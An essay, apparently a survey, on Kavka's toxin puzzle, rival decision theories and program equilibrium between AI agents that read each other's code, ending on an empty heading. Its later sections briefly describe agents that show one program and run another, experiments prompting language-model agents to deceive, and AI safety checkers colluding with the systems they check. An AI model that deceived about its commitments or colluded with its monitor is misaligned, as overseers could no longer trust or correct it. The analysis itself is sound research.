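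On Gauthier's earlier view, she should still carry out the threat. He now objects, as he does about assurances, that this view ignores what she has since learned. She may have expected the threat to fail, and made it because success would have been worth so much. But until it failed, she could believe that threatening was her best course, and now she knows that threatening has made her life worse.

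Gauthier does allow threats that are part of a policy. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating against any competitor that cuts its prices. Suppose that all five of its competitors would cut their prices without the policy, and that the policy deters four of them, gaining the firm 10 each time. The fifth cuts its prices anyway, and retaliating costs the firm 15. The firm is still 25 better off than without the policy, so by his test it should retaliate.

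The same test rules out *apocalyptic* threats, Gauthier's term for threats that would bring disaster on the person who carried them out. No gains from her policy could make up for that disaster, so she can't rationally adopt a policy that includes such a threat, however unlikely it is to fail. Gauthier accepts that she may then be unable to make the one threat that would have saved her from a serious misfortune. He also suspects that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, since the sensible response to someone who makes them may be a policy of ignoring threats.

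Finkelstein wants to treat threats more like assurances, because some legal practices seem to depend on threats. Under the old common-law rule, for example, the police could shoot a fleeing suspect who had ignored a warning, although shooting someone merely to stop him running away would normally be excessive. Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn defend carrying out threats of this kind by imagining a machine that does it automatically. They argue that if it is legitimate to set up the machine, it is legitimate to carry out the threat by hand. Finkelstein objects that the machine removes the difficulty, which is that a police officer has to choose again after the threat has failed. Someone who sets up the machine chooses only once, while the threat may still work.

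### Punishments worth carrying out

If Bill's threat to punish Rose were like the threat about the lane, repeated cooperation would depend on an intention that he could not rationally form. Whether the two threats are alike depends on what he would lose by punishing her.

Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium, from 1975, can be used to check whether a threat is empty. In an ordinary equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy while the other keeps his. Such an equilibrium can depend on an empty threat, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. In the lane case, one equilibrium is for the neighbour to keep helping and for the farmer to be ready to let the lane decay if he stops. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy at any point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. The farmer's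 threat fails this test, because if her neighbour did stop helping, she would do better to maintain the lane alone.

Grim passes this test. Once Rose has defected, each player expects the other to defect from then on, so Bill gets 1 in each round by punishing her and would get 0 by cooperating. His punishment therefore isn't a threat by Gauthier's definition, under which the person who retaliates must end up worse off for doing so.

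Tit for tat generally fails, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, because it can require retaliation that is irrational to carry out. Suppose Rose and Bill both play it, the probability of another round is 0.9, and Rose defects once. If Bill copies her defection while she copies his earlier cooperation, they will keep taking turns to exploit each other, and Bill can expect 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3 points. If he overlooks her defection and cooperates, they will return to mutual cooperation and he can expect 30. With these payoffs, tit for tat deters Rose from a single defection only if the probability of another round is at least two thirds, but above that, Bill does better not to retaliate. His intention to retaliate is then useful to have but irrational to carry out, like the intention to drink the toxin.

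Grim has a weakness that Selten's test doesn't detect, because the test covers only one player changing strategy at a time. After Rose defects, she and Bill will get 1 in every round for the rest of the game. She could apologize and suggest that they start again, and both would gain if he agreed. If she can count on him to agree, his threat to defect forever won't deter her.

A milder punishment avoids both problems. Suppose that after defecting, Rose has to do penance by cooperating for one round while Bill defects, and they then go back to cooperating. If she refuses, she owes him the same penance in the next round. With a 0.9 probability of another round, Bill can expect 32 points by accepting her penance and 30 by excusing her, so he has an ordinary reason to insist. Rose can expect 27 by doing her penance at once and 25.3 by putting it off for a round, so she has an ordinary reason to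 submit. And because defecting gains her 2 points now but loses her 3 in the next round, she does better not to defect at all.

Bill can therefore sincerely intend to punish Rose, and she can sincerely intend to cooperate. But Rose does her penance only to regain his cooperation in later rounds, so this punishment would not deter a farmer who is about to leave for Florida.

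## Predictors and policies: what rival decision theories say

Rose and Bill have reasons to cooperate because what each does now affects what the other will do later. The farmer who is leaving for Florida has no such reason, and neither does someone facing a vial of toxin after the money has arrived. But decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should consider only the effects of her act. They usually argue about this using Newcomb's problem, which Kavka's character remembers when she looks for evidence that earlier winners drank.

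### Newcomb's problem and the billionaire's offer

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The predictor has already left, so the contents of box B are already fixed. In a 2020 survey, 39 percent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent favoured taking only box B.

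Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, retells the story in a form closer to Kavka's. An evil genius gives you a sealed envelope containing a cheque, which is yours to keep, and you decide whether to give her £1,000. Several years ago she scanned your brain, and if she predicted that you would pay, she made the cheque out for £1,000,000. The size of your reward is settled before you would pay, as it is for Kavka's character before she would drink.

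The toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem differ in what causes the money to be paid. In the toxin puzzle, the agent's intention causes the payment, because the billionaire pays if the scanner detects it. Drinking the toxin causes only illness. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice causes neither the prediction nor the money. Newcomb's predictor also responds to what she thinks the agent will do, while Kavka's billionaire pays for the intention whether or not the agent drinks.

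Still, the players want similar things. *Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein 2003) describes both as being in torment. The Newcomb player would like to be the kind of person who takes one box, and then to have an unplanned change of temperament and take both.

### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

A *causal* decision theorist chooses the act she expects to have the best effects, treating everything the act cannot affect as fixed. An *evidential* decision theorist chooses the act she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. A *functional* decision theorist treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure, and chooses the output that would be best given everything that depends on it, including other people's accurate predictions of it.

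In Newcomb's problem, the evidential theorist takes only box B. She reasons that if she does, there is a 99 percent chance that it contains the million, so she can expect $990,000. If she takes both boxes, there is a 1 percent chance of the million, and with the $1,000 from box A she can expect $11,000. The causal theorist replies that her choice can't change what is in box B, so taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more, whatever the probability that box B is full.

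The functional theorist takes one box and uses the same figures as the evidential theorist, but she does not treat every correlation as the evidential theorist does. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard version of evidential theory, an agent who would enjoy smoking should give it up, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. Causal and functional theorists both smoke, since giving it up would not protect them from cancer.

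Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a predictor differs from a lesion because it works out what the agent will choose. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if they work properly, both will display 7336. In the same way, an accurate prediction and the choice it predicts are results of the same calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both "subjunctively depend" on it.

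### Midnight and the next afternoon

Suppose the agent in Kavka's puzzle has checked her bank account and must now decide whether to drink the toxin. If she is a causal decision theorist, she won't drink, because drinking would only make her ill. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she also won't drink, because she already knows whether she got the money, and drinking would give her no new evidence about it.

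If she has not checked her account, drinking might be a sign that she had the intention at midnight and was paid. Suppose she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. Drinking would then be good news overall if it made her more than one percentage point more likely to have been paid. But she remembers what she intended at midnight, and the scanner responded to that, so she would learn very little more from drinking. If past winners drank less often than past losers, as in Kavka's bracketed alternative, drinking might be a bad sign.

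At midnight, both theorists would welcome the intention to drink, because it would cause the payment and be strong evidence of it. But both can foresee that they will not drink the toxin, and if they cannot intend what they are sure they will not do, neither will get the million.

A functional theorist's answer depends on what the scan tracks. Suppose Doctor X's machine copies her brain and runs the copy forward to see whether it drinks when it faces the vial, much as Newcomb's predictor might. The copy uses her decision procedure, so it drinks, and she gets paid, only if that procedure leads her to drink. She therefore drinks even though the money is already in her account, and because she can foresee this at midnight, she can intend to.

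Now suppose the machine looks only for a pattern of brain activity that occurs at midnight in people who feel resolved to drink, whether or not they later do. How she chooses the next afternoon then makes no difference to what the machine detects, so she has no reason to drink.

Kavka's machine detects an intention, and it is not obvious which of these two machines it resembles. But suppose that a person can intend only what she expects to do, and that she predicts herself well. Then she is her own predictor. Her intention at midnight depends on her forecast, and her forecast depends on how she will choose, so the scanner indirectly tracks her later choice. These assumptions make the intention impossible for a causal theorist, but they give a functional theorist a reason to drink. This reason is weaker if she predicts herself badly, because her intention then depends less on what she would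 really do.

| | At midnight | Facing the vial, after checking her account |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theorist | Would welcome the intention, but expects not to drink | Leaves it |
| Evidential theorist | Would welcome the intention, but expects not to drink | Leaves it |
| Functional theorist, if the scan tracks her later choice | Intends to drink | Drinks |
| Functional theorist, if the scan tracks only her state at midnight | Would welcome that state, but expects not to drink | Leaves it |

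Some causal theorists would dispute the first row. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn argues that causal decision theory can justify both taking one box and drinking the toxin. He uses what he calls reflexive models, which represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her actions.

The functional theorist's rows have a different weakness. She has to consider what would follow if her procedure gave a different output than it actually does, which is like considering what would follow if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of the theory, adds that a full version will also need a theory of when two algorithms are similar. Two calculators can easily be accepted as doing the same sum, but it is much harder to determine whether a brain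 scan at midnight and a choice the next afternoon result from the same calculation.

### How accurate the scan must be

The following illustrative calculation is not Kavka's or Wapner's. Let *a* be the probability that the scan is right, *M* the value of the prize and *c* the cost of the illness. Someone who intends to drink and does so can expect *aM* − *c*. Someone who does not intend to drink, and so doesn't, is paid only if the scan is wrong, and can expect (1 − *a*)*M*. Intending and drinking is better when

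*a* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*M*).

If the illness costs $10,000 and the prize is $1,000,000, the scan has to be right more than 50.5 percent of the time.

| Scan accuracy | She intends to drink and does | She does not intend to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $490,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.505 | $495,000 | $495,000 |
| 0.6 | $590,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.9 | $890,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $0 |

The same formula applies to Newcomb's problem if *a* is the predictor's accuracy and *c* is the $1,000 that the agent gives up by leaving box A. People who take one box do better on average than people who take both whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Causal theorists accept this arithmetic but deny that it settles what to do once the boxes are on the table.

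Wapner's model, which uses a fallible lie detector, also distinguishes what someone intends from what she says she intends. In his example, someone who intends to drink but denies it can still expect 700,000, because the detector will usually catch the lie and so reveal her real intention. That is only 100,000 less than if she had told the truth. Someone who does not intend to drink and admits it can expect 100,000, half of what she could expect by lying.

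In general, intending to drink and saying so beats falsely claiming to intend it if the detector's accuracy rates for true statements and for lies add up to more than 1 + *c*/*M*. In Wapner's example, the rates add up to 1.7 and the threshold is 1.1. He estimates that existing lie detection is 70 to 80 percent accurate for both, which would also be enough.

Wapner nevertheless calls the model useless to a rational player, because it recommends an intention that he thinks she can't form. Someone who wrongly believed that drinking on Thursday could affect a deposit made on Wednesday would have a much better chance of getting the money. He calls this a "curse of rationality".

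His verdict depends on his claim that a rational player has no reason to drink. A functional theorist who thinks the scan tracks her later choice would reject this claim and could follow the model's recommendation. A causal theorist would accept the claim and object that the model wrongly lists the intention among her options. More accurate estimates of the detector's reliability would not settle which theorist is right.

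Wapner also borrows a comparison from *The philosopher's paradox* (Hoefer, Viger and Viger 2019), which defends taking one box by appealing to the coherence of a person's states of mind over time. A golfer's follow-through can't affect a ball that has already left the club, but a golfer who knew she couldn't follow through couldn't swing properly. The comparison explains why someone who is sure she won't drink the toxin can't intend to drink it. It gives less support to drinking, because a golfer can hardly stop halfway through a swing, while Kavka's character has all morning to reconsider.

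### Choosing a policy in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a problem from Derek Parfit that is closer to the harvest case. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce payment, but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

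A causal or evidential theorist gains nothing by paying once she has reached the city. She knows this in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she would pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. A functional theorist pays, because the driver's offer depended on an accurate prediction of what she would do. If the driver predicts correctly 99 percent of the time, someone who would pay can expect to be $989,010 better off than if she were left to die, compared with $10,000 for someone who would not pay.

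Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing that both boxes are full, will leave the $1,000 behind. They regard the two problems as equivalent, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the moral overtones of the desert story may explain this, and they conclude that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. But these philosophers may have a good reason to treat the cases differently, because the driver has saved someone's life in return for a promise of payment, while the agent doesn't owe it to the predictor to leave the $1,000.

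Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for functional decision theory is that agents who follow it get more of what they want. They also argue that an agent who would have been glad to commit herself beforehand should act as if she had. A defender of standard decision theory can answer that agents who do badly in these problems lack only a way to bind themselves, which is not a flaw in the theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds this answer in work by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, and calls the idea behind it the Binding Principle. The principle is that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. On this principle, leaving Kavka's character without her million would not count against a theory, since she could have won it by hiring the hitman.

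Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that an agent who could bind herself would have more options and so would face a different problem, and that doing well in that problem does not justify the advice she gets in this one. He accepts that a theory is not to blame if no rule could do better without binding, but he thinks some rules can. One is what he calls cohesive decision theory. The agent uses the beliefs and values she started with to evaluate complete strategies, which specify what to do in every decision she might face. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes. This is what she would have bound herself to do if she could, but unlike McClennen's resolute choice, it does not require her to have made a plan.

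Policies of this kind could allow some assurances that Gauthier's test rules out. In the risky version of the harvest case, for example, a farmer who chose her policy in advance would return the help even if she had bad luck, so she could sincerely give an unconditional assurance.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much harsher consequences. They imagine a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000, but she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A functional theorist refuses to pay, so the blackmailer normally leaves her alone. Suppose that the blackmailer mistakes 0.09 percent of refusers for payers. Then a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, and paying costs $1,000. So a functional theorist who is blackmailed by mistake still refuses, and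 loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

Gauthier came to reject commitments that persist like this, because they require the agent to ignore what she has learned since she made them. Meacham admits that his own proposals also have odd results. For example, an alcoholic might enjoy the atmosphere of her local bar but expect to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his rules she should go, even though she doesn't expect to stay sober.

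### Rewards for irrationality

Oesterheld and Conitzer report the common complaint that causal decision theorists tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money than evidential theorists. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied that if a good predictor rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. Their wealth does not show that they chose well. Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point against Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes when they are transparent, although most people who do so leave with $1,000 and almost all who take one leave with $1 million.

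Meacham thinks this reply shows only that causal decision theory is consistent. But he also describes an example from Arntzenius in which evidential theorists end up poorer. A baseball team has a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten games. A bet on the team pays $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, while a bet on its opponent pays $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win *her bet*. If she will win, betting on the opponent gets her $2 instead of $1. If she will lose, betting on the opponent loses her $1 instead of $2. So an evidential theorist always bets on the opponent, and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal theorist ignores the announcements, always bets on the team and can expect to win $7.

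Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could design a problem to reward any rule, even a rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, and claim that functional theorists do at least as well as anyone else in fair problems. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor fills the boxes according to the choice it expects, however the agent reaches that choice, and anyone can take one box.

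This answer works less well for the toxin. Kavka's billionaire pays for a state of mind, whatever the agent does afterwards. If the scan detects only her state at midnight, the problem isn't fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. A functional theorist who failed to get the million would have to make the same excuse as the causal theorist, that the billionaire rewards people for being irrational.

The causal theorist's reply is strongest against the view that whatever makes people rich must be rational. In *The Newxin puzzle*, Andreou (2008) constructs a case to test attempts to connect rationality more closely with success. She argues that these attempts lead us to revise the standard picture of practical rationality more radically than the debate had suggested. The reply seems weaker against the farmer's neighbour, who isn't trying to reward irrationality. He wants his corn harvested, so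 he helps people who will help him. The causal theorist can still say that the farmer gains nothing by returning the help once he has received it, but can't blame a farmer's lost harvest on an eccentric who pays people to be irrational.

### A copy of oneself and a reader of intentions

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. They choose in separate rooms, and neither can affect the other's choice. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A causal theorist defects because defecting gives her more whatever her twin does. Her twin defects too, so both get 1. An evidential theorist cooperates because her cooperating would be strong evidence that her twin is cooperating too. A functional theorist cooperates because both choices are outputs of the same procedure. Two evidential or two functional theorists therefore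 get 3 each.

The twin does not have to be perfect for an evidential theorist to favor cooperating. If the agent and her twin choose alike with probability *s*, her expected payoff is 3*s* from cooperating and 5 − 4*s* from defecting, so cooperating is better when *s* is greater than 5/7. Rose faced the same threshold when Bill could read her intention before deciding whether to post his cap.

But Rose's intention had already had its effect by the time she came to post her cap. The twin responds only to the same considerations as the agent, not to her intention. If evidential or functional decision theory is correct, the agent's reason to cooperate still applies when she acts. She can foresee this, so the toxin argument does not prevent her from intending to cooperate. If causal decision theory is correct, she has no such reason.

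The theories divide differently in a dilemma where the other player can read intentions. When the farmer has to choose, she can already see that her neighbour has harvested her corn. A causal theorist refuses to help him. So does an evidential theorist who would cooperate with her twin, because helping would give her no new evidence about what the neighbour has done.

Whether a functional decision theorist should return her neighbour's help depends on how he judged her. Suppose he worked out what she would do once her own corn was in, and would have stayed at home if he had concluded that she would refuse. His help then depended on the choice she is now making, so she should help him in return if he judges people correctly more than two thirds of the time. But if he trusts anyone with a steady voice, and hers would have been steady whatever she was going to do, she has no more reason to help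 him than she would have to drink the toxin after a scan that tracked only her state at midnight.

The neighbour, unlike the billionaire, has a strong interest in using the first method. If he relies on steady voices and she knows it, he will work in her field and get nothing back. Functional decision theory therefore supports returning help more strongly than it supports drinking the toxin. Its support for returning help is weaker when the neighbour has only a vague impression of her honesty, which may have little to do with how she will decide. Two computer programs that can read each other's code could check much more directly how the other will decide.

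## Artificial agents that can read each other's programs

The farmer's neighbour has to judge her by her voice and manner, but people who build software agents can let the other side read the program that will make the decision.

### Why commitment is an obstacle

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists commitment, understanding and communication among the main capabilities that artificial agents need in order to cooperate. Better understanding or communication would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the players have no way to make a credible promise. Some social scientists argue that whenever rational agents fail to cooperate, they lack either information or the ability to commit.

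Suppose Bill can bind himself before he and Rose play. If he binds himself to cooperate whatever she does, she defects and gets 5, and he gets 0. If he binds himself to cooperate if and only if she does, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates even if she is a straightforward maximizer. Dafoe and colleagues point out that conditional commitments like this are more powerful than unconditional ones but usually much harder to set up.

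When both players choose at once, Bill has to respond to something Rose has not yet done. And if both adopt the same condition, that condition doesn't settle whether they cooperate or defect. Programs that can read each other offer ways around both problems.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose Rose and Bill each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then either cooperates or defects. Two programs are in *program equilibrium*, a term from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work, if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, and each player gets 1 point.

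There are also equilibria in which both programs cooperate. The simplest uses a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Rose and Bill both submit it, they get 3 each. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program defects and she gets at most 1.

This equilibrium is fragile. If Rose adds a blank line to her copy, both programs defect, so Rose and Bill would have to agree on the exact text in advance. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls such a program "a poor citizen" because it refuses to cooperate with one that works the same way but is formatted differently or written in another programming language.

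### Running the other program

Rose's program could instead run Bill's program and copy the move it outputs. But if Bill's program does the same, each run starts another, and neither program ever outputs a move.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) describes a solution he had proposed earlier. It is a program that, with a small probability, cooperates without running its opponent's program. Otherwise it runs that program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of runs eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and each earlier run copies that move. If the probability is 5 percent, the chain has 20 runs on average. If Rose switches to a program that always defects, Bill's program defects 95 percent of the time, so she averages 1.2 points instead of 3.

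### Searching for proofs

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study two programs that do this, each with a limit on the length of the proofs it considers:

- CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect against it, and otherwise cooperates.
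- DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

If the limit on proof length is large enough, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate, even though CUPOD seems friendlier. CUPOD never exploits a cooperator, because it defects only when it has proved that its opponent will defect. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. These last two claims assume that the programs can prove only true statements.

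Most people expect both programs to defect instead. A DUPOC has to prove that its copy will cooperate, which depends on whether the copy can prove that the first DUPOC will cooperate, and so on. It seems that no finite proof could settle the matter, so both searches would fail. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 percent predicted mutual defection.

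The prediction is wrong because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem applies when a formal system can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. The system can then prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both DUPOCs will cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can establish this from the programs' code. So, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the statement does have such a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

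The derivation avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The programs could then combine that proof with the fact that it exists to prove that both will cooperate, and so they would cooperate. This argument proves the sentence, because it shows that both programs will cooperate if the sentence has a proof. Since the sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate.

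The same reasoning leads two CUPODs to defect. A CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other agent will defect, so the self-fulfilling prediction is that both will defect.

| | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **CUPOD** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

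The table gives the payoffs when the limit on proof length is large, with the row program's payoff first. Critch and colleagues conjectured the result when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since proved it for one proof system, with a computer-checked proof, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and turns any proof in the system into another proof of the same length, so the two programs make opposite moves when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

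DUPOC is therefore a good program to submit against another DUPOC. No program can get more than 3 against it, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate. It can also cooperate with programs that aren't copies of it. Oesterheld shows that DUPOC, two other proof-based programs and the program that runs its opponent can all cooperate with one another, although none of them cooperates with the program that looks for an exact copy of itself.

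The main practical difficulty is finding the proofs. Searching every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programs could search more efficiently. If two DUPOCs began by checking the known proof that they cooperate, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But this would help little against an unfamiliar program with complicated code, and a DUPOC defects against any program it cannot analyse.

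### What happens to the toxin argument

If Bill has submitted a DUPOC, Rose has an ordinary reason to submit one too, since it will get her 3, whereas a program that defects would get her 1. The toxin argument depends on a later choice at which she would have no sufficient reason to cooperate. Rose has no choice to make after submitting her program, because the program that Bill's program reads is also the one that makes her move.

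This avoids the toxin argument without refuting it. Like Kavka's character who hires a hitman, Rose has changed what will happen later. In Binmore's terms, she is playing a larger game. But submitting a program has two advantages over hiring a hitman or leaving a deposit with a lawyer. It can make Rose's cooperation depend on Bill's, and it doesn't need anyone to enforce a penalty.

Someone might object that the program is the agent here and does face a choice. When a DUPOC finds its proof, it is in much the same position as the farmer whose corn is already harvested: the other program will cooperate, and defecting would earn 5. But DUPOC never compares payoffs, because its code doesn't mention them.

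Suppose Rose submits a program that does compare them. It predicts Bill's move and then makes whichever move earns more against it. This program always defects, because defecting earns more whatever it predicts. Bill's DUPOC can't prove that it will cooperate, so both programs defect and get 1. The toxin argument applies to this program, because it makes a fresh choice at the last step and its opponent can see that it will. (A program that followed functional decision theory could compare payoffs and still cooperate, by treating Bill's proof as dependent on its own choice.)

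An AI system that reasons about its situation before each action may be more like this program than like DUPOC. Letting others inspect such a system would show them how it decides without committing it to cooperate, and what they see might be a reason not to trust it.

### When the program can change

The farmer's problem also returns if Rose can replace her program after Bill's has read it, or if she shows him one program and runs another. Once Bill's program is set to cooperate, she could switch to a program that defects and get 5 instead of 3. If Bill foresees this, reading her program gives him no reason to cooperate. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions both incomplete inspection and later modification as problems for this kind of commitment.

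Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. Suppose that for any program a player might submit, she could find another that looks the same to her opponent and makes any move she likes. If this is true of both players, the only stable outcomes in which neither randomizes are those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. In their example, one player can only test the other's program on sample inputs. The other player can then submit a program that cooperates in the tests and defects in the real game, unless the program cannot tell the two apart.

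Inspection can be useful even when it is imperfect. Suppose Bill's program looks like a DUPOC, but he has a probability *h* of replacing it with one that defects. If Rose submits a DUPOC, she gets 3 when he fails and 0 when he succeeds, or 3(1 − *h*) on average. If she submits a program that defects, she gets 1 either way. So she should submit the DUPOC if *h* is less than two thirds. Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments in which programs had only partial information about each other, and found that more information made more cooperation possible.

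Current AI systems would be hard to inspect even if their developers shared everything. Levine points out that engineers often cannot understand how the systems they trained reach their answers, except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning. Bill might therefore have a complete copy of Rose's system and still be unable to prove what it will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Lie* that some language models treat announcements as binding and others do not, so a system's announcements are also an uncertain guide to what it will do.

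### Programs and strategies that language models read

Language models can read and write short programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code.

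The researchers then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play ten-round dilemmas against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each game, the agents could see their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. But in a simulation of how these agents would evolve, a population of deceptive agents was as stable as one of cooperative agents.

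This is only limited evidence about program equilibrium, because the agents' programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first game and then relied increasingly on simple reciprocal strategies like tit for tat. Much of their cooperation may therefore have come from the ordinary reasons to cooperate in a repeated game.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, reports that analysing opponents' code went very badly in a 2013 tournament open to any program. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. In Glass's own tournament, the strategies are short documents in plain English. One player can share a sum equally with another or keep all of it. A language model reads both players' documents, then applies the first player's strategy to make the decision.

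Of the nine strategies, the most successful was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. But sharing required little sacrifice in this game, since being shared with was worth about five times what an agent gave up by sharing. And because the language model makes the decision, the author of a strategy cannot abandon it, so the rules of the tournament provide the commitment that the farmer lacks.

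### Learning when to commit

The programs described so far follow conditions that somebody wrote for them. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to work out for themselves what to propose and when to commit. In each round, every agent proposes an action of its own. All the agents then see the proposals and decide whether to commit to them. If they all commit, the system carries out the proposals; otherwise, each agent chooses freely.

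In a single prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect if any of them had not committed. Agents that learned independently with no way to commit also ended up defecting, as did agents that could agree to pay each other. Agents with a mediator that aimed to maximize everyone's total payoff came closest to the new method's results.

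The researchers also tried three other games:

- In a *grid game* lasting 16 steps, two agents start at opposite ends of a row of squares. At each step, an agent gains one point for every square it has advanced and loses two for every square the other has advanced. Agents that could commit learned to hold back, and the others did not.
- In a *repeated conflict game*, an agent can give way to the other, which costs it 1 point and earns the other 2. No agreement about a single round can benefit both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, for an average of half a point each per round.
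- In a *public goods game* with up to ten agents, each does best by letting the others contribute. Most agents learned to contribute, and more than 99 percent of joint proposals won everyone's agreement.

In these experiments the system enforces every commitment, so an agent never has to decide whether to keep one. The results show that self-interested agents can learn to use a reliable commitment device, but not that they become trustworthy without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents even learned to accept proposals under which they would defect while the other agent cooperated.

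### Threats and races to commit

Dafoe and colleagues warn that the ability to commit helps agents make threats as well as promises. In Gauthier's example of the shared lane, the farmer cannot sincerely threaten to stop maintaining it. But she could hand the work to a program that stops whenever her neighbour stops. Her threat would then be credible, and the program would carry it out even if he had stopped only because he was ill. Programs could also make the apocalyptic threats that Gauthier thought no rational person could sincerely make. The difficulty that prevents the farmer from giving a useful assurance also protects people from some threats, and they lose that protection when commitment devices remove the difficulty.

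Agents may also race to commit first. Suppose Rose can submit a program that she can't change, and Bill sees it before choosing his own. Her program cooperates half the time if his always cooperates, and otherwise it always defects. Bill averages 1.5 points if his program always cooperates and at most 1 if it doesn't, so he chooses one that always cooperates, and Rose averages 4. If Bill could submit his program first, he could do the same to her. If both rush to submit such programs before seeing the other's, neither program meets the other's condition, and both players get 1.

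Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments requiring everyone's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation over coercion. The device that Zhu and colleagues designed requires such consent, so if an agent rejects an unfair proposal, nobody has to follow it.

But consent does not protect third parties. Some AI safety methods have one system check another, and these methods fail if the two systems collude. Duclaux and colleagues model this collusion as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They treat the finding that agents cooperate more when they know more about each other as a reason to control how much agents can find out.

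## Are intentions to cooperate readable and kept? Experiments with people and language models

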